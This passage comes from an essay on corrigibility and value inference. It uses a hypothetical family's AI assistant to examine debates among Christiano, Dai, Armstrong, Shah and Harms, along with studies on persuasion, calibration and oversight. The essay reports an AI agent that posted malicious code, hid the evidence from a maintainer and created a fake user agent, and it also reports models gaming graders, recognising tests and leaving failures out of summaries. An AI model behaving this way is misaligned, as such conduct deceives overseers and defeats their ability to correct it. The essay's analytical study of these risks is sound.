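Suppose the assistant offers Ruth this kind of conversation about the education fund. It gives too much weight to arguments about total benefit, which favor Lena here because she would gain more from an expensive course than Jonas would lose. It presents what it believes is a fair case for equal shares, and truthfully says it is only 80% confident. Ruth gives up her belief in equal shares, and every record of the conversation shows an assistant being open about its uncertainty.

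Christiano had proposed checking for manipulation by asking the AI what it was trying to achieve and then probing its answers for inconsistencies. An AI with something to hide would have to tell more and more lies. This is a sensible test for deception, but Dai's adviser would pass it, because its answers are true and its bias is consistent. Stuart Armstrong added that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers. His essay describes a valet who brings the family photo albums to an old billionaire who is deciding what to leave each grandnephew. The billionaire won't get through all the albums, so the valet's choice of which photos to put on top can change the will.

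Christiano replied that people who need to settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, not one that eliminates moral error. Dai said he wasn't asking for that either, but wanted an AI as competent in moral philosophy as in science and persuasion. He also pointed out that users may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies would determine much of the change. Christiano agreed that corrigibility alone doesn't solve these problems, but considered them a significantly lower priority.

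Christiano's comparison with unaided reflection seems fair, since Ruth could also reach a wrong conclusion alone or after talking to her sister. The adviser is a problem if it makes a wrong conclusion more likely, which depends partly on how good its moral judgement is and partly on how persuasive it is. Rohin Shah suggested that the AI should ideally list the ways it could convince the user and ask which of them the user would endorse. This would give Ruth some control over the conversation, but wouldn't reveal a bias that neither she nor the AI could see.

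### How people respond to open persuasion

Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them doesn't seem to protect people much. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, those participants' attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, with no clear sign that the effect was growing. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes about ten times as much.

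The open conversation was also devoted to the topic, so its larger effect doesn't mean that openness makes arguments more persuasive. The weak covert effect is mildly reassuring about a small bias in an assistant's everyday remarks. But Dai's adviser asks for a conversation devoted to the topic, the kind that had the larger effect.

AI seems to persuade people largely by supplying information, as a helpful adviser would. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, championship debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, apparently because it could produce more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Ruth might therefore ask for a short case on each side and a few days to think, although short cases would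 also leave out information she needs.

People may also put up less resistance to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with what they believed was either a person or an AI. An AI wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. If Ruth doesn't bother to object, the assistant loses a chance to learn that it has overlooked something.

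Honesty does help when the danger is false information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the theory. Instructing it to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to mislead, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Neither remedy would help with Dai's adviser, whose statements are already accurate and whose mistake nobody has noticed.

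### Whether stated confidence identifies the errors

An assistant is *calibrated* if it is right 95% of the time when it says it is 95% sure, and similarly for other levels of confidence. A calibrated assistant may still be unable to identify its errors. Suppose two assistants each make 1,000 decisions and get 50 wrong. One says it is 95% sure of every decision. The other says it is 99% sure of 900 decisions, of which nine are wrong, and 59% sure of the other 100, of which 41 are wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps Ruth choose which decisions to check. At a minute each, she could answer questions about all 100 doubtful decisions within her Sunday sessions over half a year, and prevent up to 41 of the 50 errors.

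Current models don't reliably volunteer this kind of information. The Claude models that altered AlShikh's business instructions usually admitted it when challenged, but by then somebody had noticed the change.

Training a model to admit mistakes is easier when the trainer knows what the mistakes are. A failed program or a fabricated citation can serve as an example because somebody can check it. For value-inference errors, the trainer would need people whose wishes were already on record, and would have to reward the model for doubting its guesses only when they were wrong. Training on ratings from satisfied users could instead teach the model not to admit mistakes, as with the assistant that learned to leave failed repairs out of its summaries.

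Even when an assistant discloses its assumptions, people may not use them well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that displaying an agent's assumptions raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. If the assistant tells Ruth that it is 80% sure she can accept a higher excess, she may treat this as a recommendation. She would learn more if it named the assumption and asked her about it.

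### Which questions to ask first

The assistant makes 40 decisions a week, and Ruth has ten minutes for its questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve every action an agent takes, and recommends basing human intervention on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A question's value is roughly the chance that the assistant's assumption is wrong, times the loss if it is, times the chance that the answer will prevent the loss. Dividing that value by the minutes the question takes gives an order of priority. All the figures below are invented, and each loss is the amount the family would pay to avoid that error.

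| Question | Chance the assumption is wrong | Loss if wrong | Chance her answer prevents it | Minutes | Expected saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you wait six months for an insurance payment after a bad winter? | 20% | £3,000 | 90% | 1 | £540 |
| May I have the pear tree felled? | 10% | £5,000 | 100% | 1 | £500 |
| Should I usually pick the cheaper option for small purchases? | 30% | £2,000 | 80% | 2 | £240 |
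| Would you risk a £2,500 bill to save £180 a year? | 40% | £300 | 90% | 2 | £54 |
| Which paint would you like on the back door? | 50% | £20 | 100% | 1 | £10 |
| Do you accept the insurance pool's rules on deferred payment? | 20% | £3,000 | 10% | 10 | £6 |

The assistant is least sure about the paint, but asking about it is nearly the least useful question. The first and last rows concern the same rule, but asking about the rule's effect on the family is 90 times as valuable as asking about its wording. One question about small purchases can correct a belief that affects 2,000 choices a year. The assistant should also give lower priority to errors that Ruth would notice in time anyway, such as letting a roofer wake her after a night shift.

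Unnecessary questions take time and can also make the necessary ones less useful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a case in which only the AI knows whether a proposal is of a risky type and only the person knows whether that risk matters to them. If the AI asks only about risky proposals, the person knows to be careful when it asks. If it also asks about harmless ones, the person can't tell which are risky, and either approves everything, which makes the questions useless, or refuses everything and loses the good proposals. Ruth would have the same difficulty if the assistant marked every line of the Sunday summary "please confirm".

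*The Oversight Game* (2025) separates deciding when to use limited human oversight from inferring what the person wants. That is harder here because the assistant has to know what the Brandts care about to estimate how much an error would cost them. An assistant that knew nothing of the tree's history might put the loss from felling it at £50, and the question would fall to the bottom of the table. The Singapore document also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. If Ruth judges reliability by the errors she has noticed, she will give the assistant the most freedom where she notices the fewest errors.

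### Errors that disclosure would expose

Disclosure would work well for some of the Brandts' problems and hardly at all for others.

| Error | What the assistant would need to doubt | What an honest assistant would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher insurance excess | How much the family fears a large winter bill | Ask a question that Ruth can answer at once |
| Cancelled gutter clearing | Whether the family would rather save now or protect the house | Ask before the gutters block, long before anyone could see damage |
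| Old cable in Karl's room | How much extra fire risk the family would accept to save £800 | Ask, though Ruth will understand only if the question is about Karl's safety and not the wiring |
| Pump instead of drain | Whether the family minds mud more than it wants a workshop | Ask, but only if it has found the drain |
| Replacing Hale | Whether anything besides price and workmanship matters | Say nothing, because it sees no doubt to report |
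| Biased advice on the education fund | Its own way of weighing moral arguments | Report its confidence sincerely and persuade Ruth anyway |

In the first four cases, disclosure gives Ruth an easier task than recognising a bad result. It can also prevent harm that would otherwise appear too late to correct. But disclosure depends on the assistant being unsure, and in each case as it actually happened, the assistant had already reached a conclusion about what the family wanted.

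Reporting changes as well as doubts could expose some confident errors. "A different roofer will come on Thursday" expresses no uncertainty, but if the assistant told Karl as well as Ruth, he might ask what had happened to Hale. The assistant could also ask an open question before changing a long-standing arrangement, such as whether anyone in the house would miss it. It could ask this without having thought of Karl's coffee, as long as it allowed that the family might have reasons it doesn't know about. Neither measure would help with the education fund, because Ruth already knows what the assistant proposes and has come to agree with it.

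## Whether undetected errors defeat the case for relying on correction

Ruth's sister thinks the family worries too much. If the assistant gets something wrong, they can just tell it. Spelled out, her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The assistant accepts correction.
2. The family notices serious errors in time.
3. The assistant fixes the errors that the family notices.
4. The errors that remain do little harm.
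5. Therefore, it is tolerable for the assistant to be imperfect at working out what the family wants.

The argument needs premise 4 because errors too small to notice can still add up to a serious loss. Some of the premises are more plausible than others in the Brandts' case.

| Premise | How well it holds for the Brandts |
|---|---|
| The assistant accepts correction | Holds, because we assumed an assistant that reverses any decision on request |
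| The family notices serious errors in time | Under the most strain: nobody noticed what was wrong with the insurance excess, the old cable or the loss of Hale, and Karl noticed the felled tree too late |
| The assistant fixes noticed errors | Mostly holds, though replacing one thin shirt doesn't change the belief that led to it |
| The remaining errors do little harm | Under strain: some unnoticed errors are large, and a thousand small ones cost £1,000 |

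It matters more which errors the family notices than how many. Suppose the assistant makes ten errors in a year, nine costing £50 each and one costing £5,000. If Ruth catches only the £5,000 error, the family loses £450, but if she catches only the other nine, it loses £5,000. The argument works best where serious errors are also easy to notice, as a missed mortgage payment would be. However, the experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected that the most serious failures of AI agents would tend to be the hardest to notice.

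### Why a rough idea of someone's wishes might be enough

Paul Christiano's defence of correction is more developed than the sister's, and it starts from what the assistant wants instead of what people notice. In 2017 he considered an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to switch the AI off and knowing what it is doing. This AI stops when someone presses the off button because that is what the person wants. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, has a reason to defer only while it is unsure of the value of its plan.

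Christiano argued that a rough understanding of people's preferences is enough for an AI to predict the ones that matter most here, even if it gets others wrong. An assistant needs to know very little about Ruth to predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her. If it is considering a plan because the plan would mislead her, it should easily predict that she would object. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought such predictions might seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that they are objectively easy, because recognising from a description that a plan would mislead someone takes less skill than devising the plan.

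Christiano also expected smarter systems to be better at predicting what their overseers would object to. If developers can build systems that predict this well enough to be corrigible, more capable successors should manage it too, and there should be plenty of evidence long before anyone builds a superintelligence. He limited this claim to situations like those in training. He thought corrigibility learned from examples could fail elsewhere and would need separate protection, such as training on deliberately difficult cases.

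The argument is persuasive about lies and off switches, but it gives less support to the premise that the family notices serious errors in time. The assistant has known from the first day that Ruth wants to hear about anything important, but it didn't know that Hale's coffee with Karl was important. Choosing what to put in a one-page summary for someone takes a detailed understanding of them, whereas a rough one is enough to know that they want to stay informed.

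### The basin of attraction

AI systems may increasingly help build their successors, and could pass on their own mistakes. Christiano thought most agents would, because an agent generally prefers successors that share its preferences, including any distortions. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Agents that start with many different mistakes should therefore converge, which is why Christiano called corrigibility a basin of attraction.

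An agent that accepts correction only as a means to another end doesn't have this protection. Suppose an AI pursues what it believes are Ruth's long-term values and lets her correct it only because that usually serves them. If it has those values slightly wrong, it will see a correction that would fix the mistake as an obstacle. Christiano thought the same could happen to a robot that defers to people only to learn their values, if the values it infers differ from those they would settle on after reflection.

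Yudkowsky was warier of relying on learned corrigibility, because an AI might behave well while it was less capable than people and then do something extreme when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. He wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how an AI reasons, not to be a rule that it might later reinterpret. But he gave only about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. He also called his account of the basin a simplification.

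The Brandts' assistant is the kind of agent he had in mind. It wants its picture of the family to improve, and if Ruth complained about the thin shirts, it would revise its view of how much the family cares about thrift. It gets no such signal about Hale, because nobody has complained and it has no doubts of its own. Wanting to improve is still an advantage, since it might lead the assistant to ask Karl how he was getting on. But the assistant would decide where to look for mistakes using the same picture of the family that needs correcting.

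### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano's narrow definition of alignment by separating motivation (getting an AI to try to do what we want) from competence (making it good enough to succeed). He preferred this to defining the behaviour we want and then working out how to produce it. He thought the most urgent difficulty was in motivation. He expected a well-motivated AI to make mistakes, but considered it much less likely to cause something like human extinction, though it still could, for example by building a successor that wasn't aligned.

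Wei Dai found the division useful but didn't think it separated urgent problems from less urgent ones. He argued that an AI needs competence as well as good motives to help people understand their own values and to defend those values against manipulation by other AI systems. Shah was also less optimistic about manipulation, because resisting it probably takes great competence and an AI might not have time to acquire that competence. But he thought the problem was further away and so less urgent.

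All of the Brandts' cases are failures of competence in Shah's sense. His division is a good reason to expect that the assistant won't sell the house for purposes of its own. It gives little support to the premise that the remaining errors do little harm, because Shah is comparing them with human extinction, and almost any household loss is small next to that.

### Training that rewards high scores

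Christiano has become much more worried about motivation. His September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites the continued difficulty of alignment as one reason to fear an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned in his Hinton Lectures that November of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, described training on people's ratings as a temporary fix, saying that it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping, and that systems are learning to game the grading.

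Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request.

An agent that hides its actions from a maintainer has presumably predicted that the maintainer would object. This fits Christiano's view that such predictions are fairly easy, but an agent can use the same prediction either to avoid the action or to conceal it.

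The journalist 钟 (2026), in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, describes an OpenAI experiment on what models do with this ability. Researchers trained two copies of a model on documents saying that a grader preferred one of two harmless coding styles and that someone else, such as the user or the developer, preferred the other. The preferences were swapped between the copies, so the difference in their behaviour showed whose preference they followed. The researchers repeated this at successive stages of training that rewarded capability alone. The models increasingly sided with the grader, but when the documents set the user against the developer, they did not increasingly favour either one. In one case, a model that had been asked for a random odd number answered 4, because leftover data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. None of the models in the main test had received safety training, so released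 models may behave differently.

The 2026 lectures also weaken Christiano's earlier expectation that developers would get clear evidence in advance. He said that systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a system will behave in use. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

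These warnings concern AI that isn't intent-aligned, so they don't apply to an honest assistant like the Brandts'. But they cast doubt on whether a real family would get such an assistant, and therefore on the premise that it accepts correction. According to the basin argument, a roughly corrigible system might stay corrigible, but training for high scores may not produce such a system.

### The valet and the billionaire

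Stuart Armstrong's objection applies even to an assistant that means well. In *The limits of corrigibility*, a valet chooses photographs for a billionaire who is writing his will. Putting the best pictures of one grandnephew on top would clearly manipulate the billionaire. A representative selection would be better, and asking him what he wants to base his decision on, then choosing pictures relevant to that, would be better still.

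Armstrong then makes the case harder. Suppose the billionaire says he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it with a little coaxing. It isn't obvious whether the valet should coax him, or what to do if the coaxing fails. Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is seriously mistaken about what he was like then. A valet who wants to keep him in control has to choose whether to follow him as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he believes he was.

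In the last version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs or appeal to his emotions. Either approach would fit the billionaire's vague ideas, but the two could lead to different gifts and leave him with different values.

Armstrong argued from these cases that a list of forbidden methods can't define strong corrigibility. An AI could probably learn not to trick, threaten or bully people. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, banning unpleasant methods would achieve little. The definition would have to compare what a person ends up doing, believing and valuing with an idealised version of that outcome. To make that comparison, the AI would need to do almost all the work of establishing what people truly value. Armstrong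 asked why it shouldn't then simply pursue those values. He still thought weaker forms of corrigibility could help as "training wheels" while people worked out what AI should value.

Christiano answered that corrigibility depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. He doesn't want an AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation, and the AI can know this about him without knowing what he ought to value. If it admits that it is trying to make him believe something, he can tell it to stop. Armstrong thought this was an improvement but noted that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as he could. The reply also doesn't help much with the charity, where the valet has to work out the billionaire's preferences.

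Shah also judged corrigibility by motive. An AI that steers the billionaire towards administrative costs is corrigible if it does so because it has noticed that he is very frugal, but not if it does so because that makes charities easier for it to compare. On this view, nearly everything the valet might do for the charity is corrigible as long as he has no ulterior motive.

These replies show that corrigibility can be a meaningful property without a full theory of human values. But an assistant that is corrigible in this sense can still do harm. The Brandts' assistant put the growing savings balance at the top of the Sunday summary because it had noticed that the family was careful with money. It would pass Shah's test, but Ruth still missed two summers at the coast with her children because of that choice. Armstrong seems right that a property strong enough to rule out such results has to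 refer to outcomes, but Christiano and Shah never claimed that theirs was that strong.

An AI that believed it had worked out people's values could be wrong, and nobody could be sure that it wasn't, so its willingness to stop would still be useful. This also answers Armstrong's question about simply pursuing those values.

### A moral catastrophe that nobody recognises

Dai pressed Christiano on errors that neither an AI nor its user would notice. One example was "mindcrime", harm to conscious beings that exist only inside a computation, such as a very detailed simulation. Dai asked whether an AI that saw nothing wrong with this would violate alignment. Christiano said it wouldn't, since the AI would be trying to do what its user wants and making a moral error. He said an AI that secretly plotted to kill everyone would violate alignment, since it would hide the plot because it knew the user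 would object. He accepted that an AI could technically kill everyone by mistake and still count as aligned, and thought any sensible definition of alignment would allow this.

He did not define "aligned" as "leads to good long-term outcomes" because work on alignment would then include almost anything that reduces the risk of catastrophe, such as the physics needed to avoid an accident in a high-energy experiment. That is a fair reason to keep the definition narrow, but under the narrow definition, calling an AI "aligned" offers no assurance that it will avoid a moral catastrophe.

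A small version of this could happen to the Brandts. Suppose the assistant hires a cleaning firm that is cheap because it underpays its workers. The assistant knows this, but believes that the family cares only about the price and a clean kitchen. Ruth would be appalled if she knew. But the kitchen is clean, and the cleaners don't know that she would want to hear from them. The cleaners suffer from the error, but they aren't the assistant's principals, so they have no power to correct it.

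Another participant in the debate imagined such an error on a global scale. A corrigible AI that seeks people's approval at every step ends war and disease and lets nearly everyone move into a virtual world, where they choose permanent bliss. One of the few people left outside notices that wild animals are suffering. The AI agrees that the others would have wanted to help if they had thought about it before choosing bliss, but they never did, and now they don't want to be disturbed. The AI also runs simulations of tortured beings to work out how best to keep people happy, and no one in the virtual world objects to any of this.

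Christiano asked why people with far more time and intelligence than we have would choose so badly. He added that one could tell the same story about a civilisation that gradually became more powerful without building AI. He similarly told Dai that people also make moral errors without AI, and that he only wanted AI to leave them no worse off than ordinary reflection would.

Dai had reasons to think AI could leave people worse off. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and human values might be just as unreliable in unfamiliar situations. AI could give people great power faster than their moral ideas could develop. Even an AI sincerely looking for ways to improve the world might in effect search for the options that people misjudge most. Christiano also took the question of speed seriously, but considered it separate from alignment.

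His comparison with unaided people helps to decide how much to blame the AI, but it is less useful for deciding whether the AI's errors are tolerable. If Ruth hired the cheap cleaners herself, she might meet one of them on the stairs and ask about the job. The assistant could hire cleaners, gardeners and decorators on the same principle in an afternoon, without any of them speaking to her.

### A basin that moves with its user

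Armstrong's example of a senile billionaire raises the question of whom an AI should be corrigible to, and Dai applied that question to the basin of attraction. If the AI is corrigible to its user as she was at the start, and it then persuades her to adopt a mistaken value, nothing draws it back towards her original view, so there is no basin. If it is corrigible to her as she is today, there may be a basin, but it moves whenever her values change, and the AI can help change them.

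Christiano chose the current user, because otherwise there would be no basin. He accepted that the user, the AI or anything else could move it. The AI's job was to influence the user's values only in the way the user wanted. But if the AI is slightly wrong about what kind of influence that is, corrigibility does nothing to stop the compounding errors Dai feared. Ruth's gradual shift towards thrift is a mild example.

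How much harm such a shift could do depends partly on what values are. Dai compared people's values with mathematicians' beliefs. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, as well as having preferences about how those beliefs develop. If moral questions also have right answers, Ruth could welcome every change in her values and still end up badly wrong. If values are only a matter of what people endorse, the harm is smaller, because her final values will at least be her own. Dai thought we can't yet be sure which view is correct, and that Christiano's talk of preferences about how values evolve made the problem look easier and less serious than it might be.

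The moving basin is a problem even if no moral truth exists apart from people's values. Ruth can drift away from her reflective preferences while agreeing with the assistant every week. She would then see no reason to correct it, even if it would accept correction.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

In 2024 the AI researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, and he considered it a mistake to add others. Such an AI would treat itself as a flawed tool and focus on helping its principal find and fix its flaws. Its actions would be visible, easy to reverse, and understandable to a person who took the time. Harms argued that corrigibility is a simpler target than human values, so imperfect training is more likely to hit it. Most goals also give an AI a reason to protect them from change, whereas a largely corrigible AI would let people correct the part of it that isn't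 corrigible yet.

This design leaves moral judgement mostly to the principal. If its principal asked for a biological weapon, Harms's AI would check repeatedly that they understood the consequences, and then build it. Harms thought misuse was probably the approach's greatest flaw. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. According to the survey, building agents that defer to legitimate authority and also keep ethical limits is an unsolved problem.

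Harms believed that a corrigible AI wouldn't need to start out knowing much about human values, but it would still need value inference. In his example, an AI asked for coffee first checks that nobody will be upset if it moves or uses the coffee. A corrigible assistant replacing Hale would have to make the same kind of check, and could wrongly conclude that nobody would mind.

Formal work has concentrated on making AI accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) turns a goal that resists correction into one that accepts it. Each action, a, has two versions, a₀, which rejects updates to the AI's goal, and a₁, which accepts them. Let Q(s, a₀) be the value, under the original goal, of taking the action in situation s while rejecting updates at no cost. The new reward is

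R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × [1 if i = 1, otherwise 0],

where δ is a small positive bonus. The AI gets credit for what it could have achieved without being corrected, plus a little extra for accepting correction.

Suppose dropping Hale is worth 10 to an assistant that cares only about bills, but only 4 if Ruth is likely to overrule it. Disabling her stop button first would use up 1 and leave it with 9, so it has a reason to do that. With the new reward, leaving the button alone and accepting updates earns 10 + δ, while disabling it earns at most 9 + δ, so the assistant leaves it alone. Ruth can now overrule the assistant, but she still doesn't know she has a reason to.

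### Three conclusions

One possible conclusion is that correction is good enough for ordinary stakes. Most of the assistant's decisions are about bills, paint, appointments and the like, where the family will notice a bad error or can easily tolerate it. People rely on accountants and builders in a similar way, and Ruth and Tomas would make plenty of mistakes without the assistant. But this view offers no assurance about large or lasting harms that nobody sees, like the extra fire risk in Karl's room. It also means accepting some loss in small matters, which could add up to a large loss if millions of families share the same assistant.

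Another conclusion is that good motives aren't enough in a highly capable AI, so intent alignment has to include good value inference. This is close to Dai's demand that an AI be as competent in moral matters as it is in science and persuasion. Good value inference would be the most direct remedy for errors that neither the family nor the assistant suspects. But including it in intent alignment blurs the distinction between motivation and competence, and makes the research problem broader and perhaps less manageable. Developers would also need to tell whether an AI's value inference was good enough, which is hard when the errors that matter most here are the ones people don't notice. An assistant that became confident it understood the family might also be less willing to obey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes the work of Milli and colleagues on obedient robots to show that obedience doesn't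 always lead to good results.

Developers can accept this conclusion without changing Christiano's definition. They could still call an AI "aligned" if it is trying to help, but require it to meet a separate standard for inferring values before they give it powerful or far-reaching tasks.

A third conclusion is that an assistant should act only where its principal can judge what it does. In the discussion of the virtual world, one participant suggested limiting an AI's capabilities or confining it to narrow domains, and the story's author agreed that this could substantially reduce the risk of manipulation. Such limits give up much of what a more capable assistant could offer, as they did for Conitzer's ants. Suppose the assistant saves the Brandts £3,000 a year, but only £1,000 of that comes from decisions Ruth can judge. Confining it to those decisions costs them £2,000 a year, which is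 worth paying only if undetected errors in the other decisions cost more, and nobody in the house can measure what those errors cost.

The three conclusions would lead to different results for the Brandts. The middle column assumes that developers have made the assistant good at value inference.

| Decision | Rely on correction | Require good value inference | Act only where Ruth can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
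| Paint for the back door | Chooses, and repaints if anyone objects | Chooses a colour they like | Chooses, and repaints if anyone objects |
| Insurance pool | Joins, and the family may discover the delay after a bad winter | Stays out | Stays out unless somebody explains the delay to Ruth |
| Replacing Hale | Replaces him, and nobody objects | Keeps him | Replaces him, because Ruth can judge the price and the work |
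| Pump or drain | Fits the pump | Fits the drain, if it finds that option | Fits the pump, because Ruth can see that the cellar is dry |
| Underpaid cleaners | Hires them | Looks for another firm | Hires them, because Ruth can see that the kitchen is clean |

Limiting the assistant to what Ruth can judge would protect the family from errors involving the 90 pages of insurance rules, but not from the loss of Hale, the pump or the underpaid cleaners. The rule would still allow the cleaning, for example, because Ruth can judge whether a kitchen is clean. To prevent these other errors, the rule would have to cover every effect she cares about, and the assistant would need to know what those effects were.

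The Brandts could also rely on correction for minor decisions and impose stricter conditions on important ones. But Ruth can't sort 40 decisions a week into these two groups in ten minutes. If the assistant sorts them, an error in value inference can affect the sorting, just as it can affect which questions the assistant thinks are worth asking.
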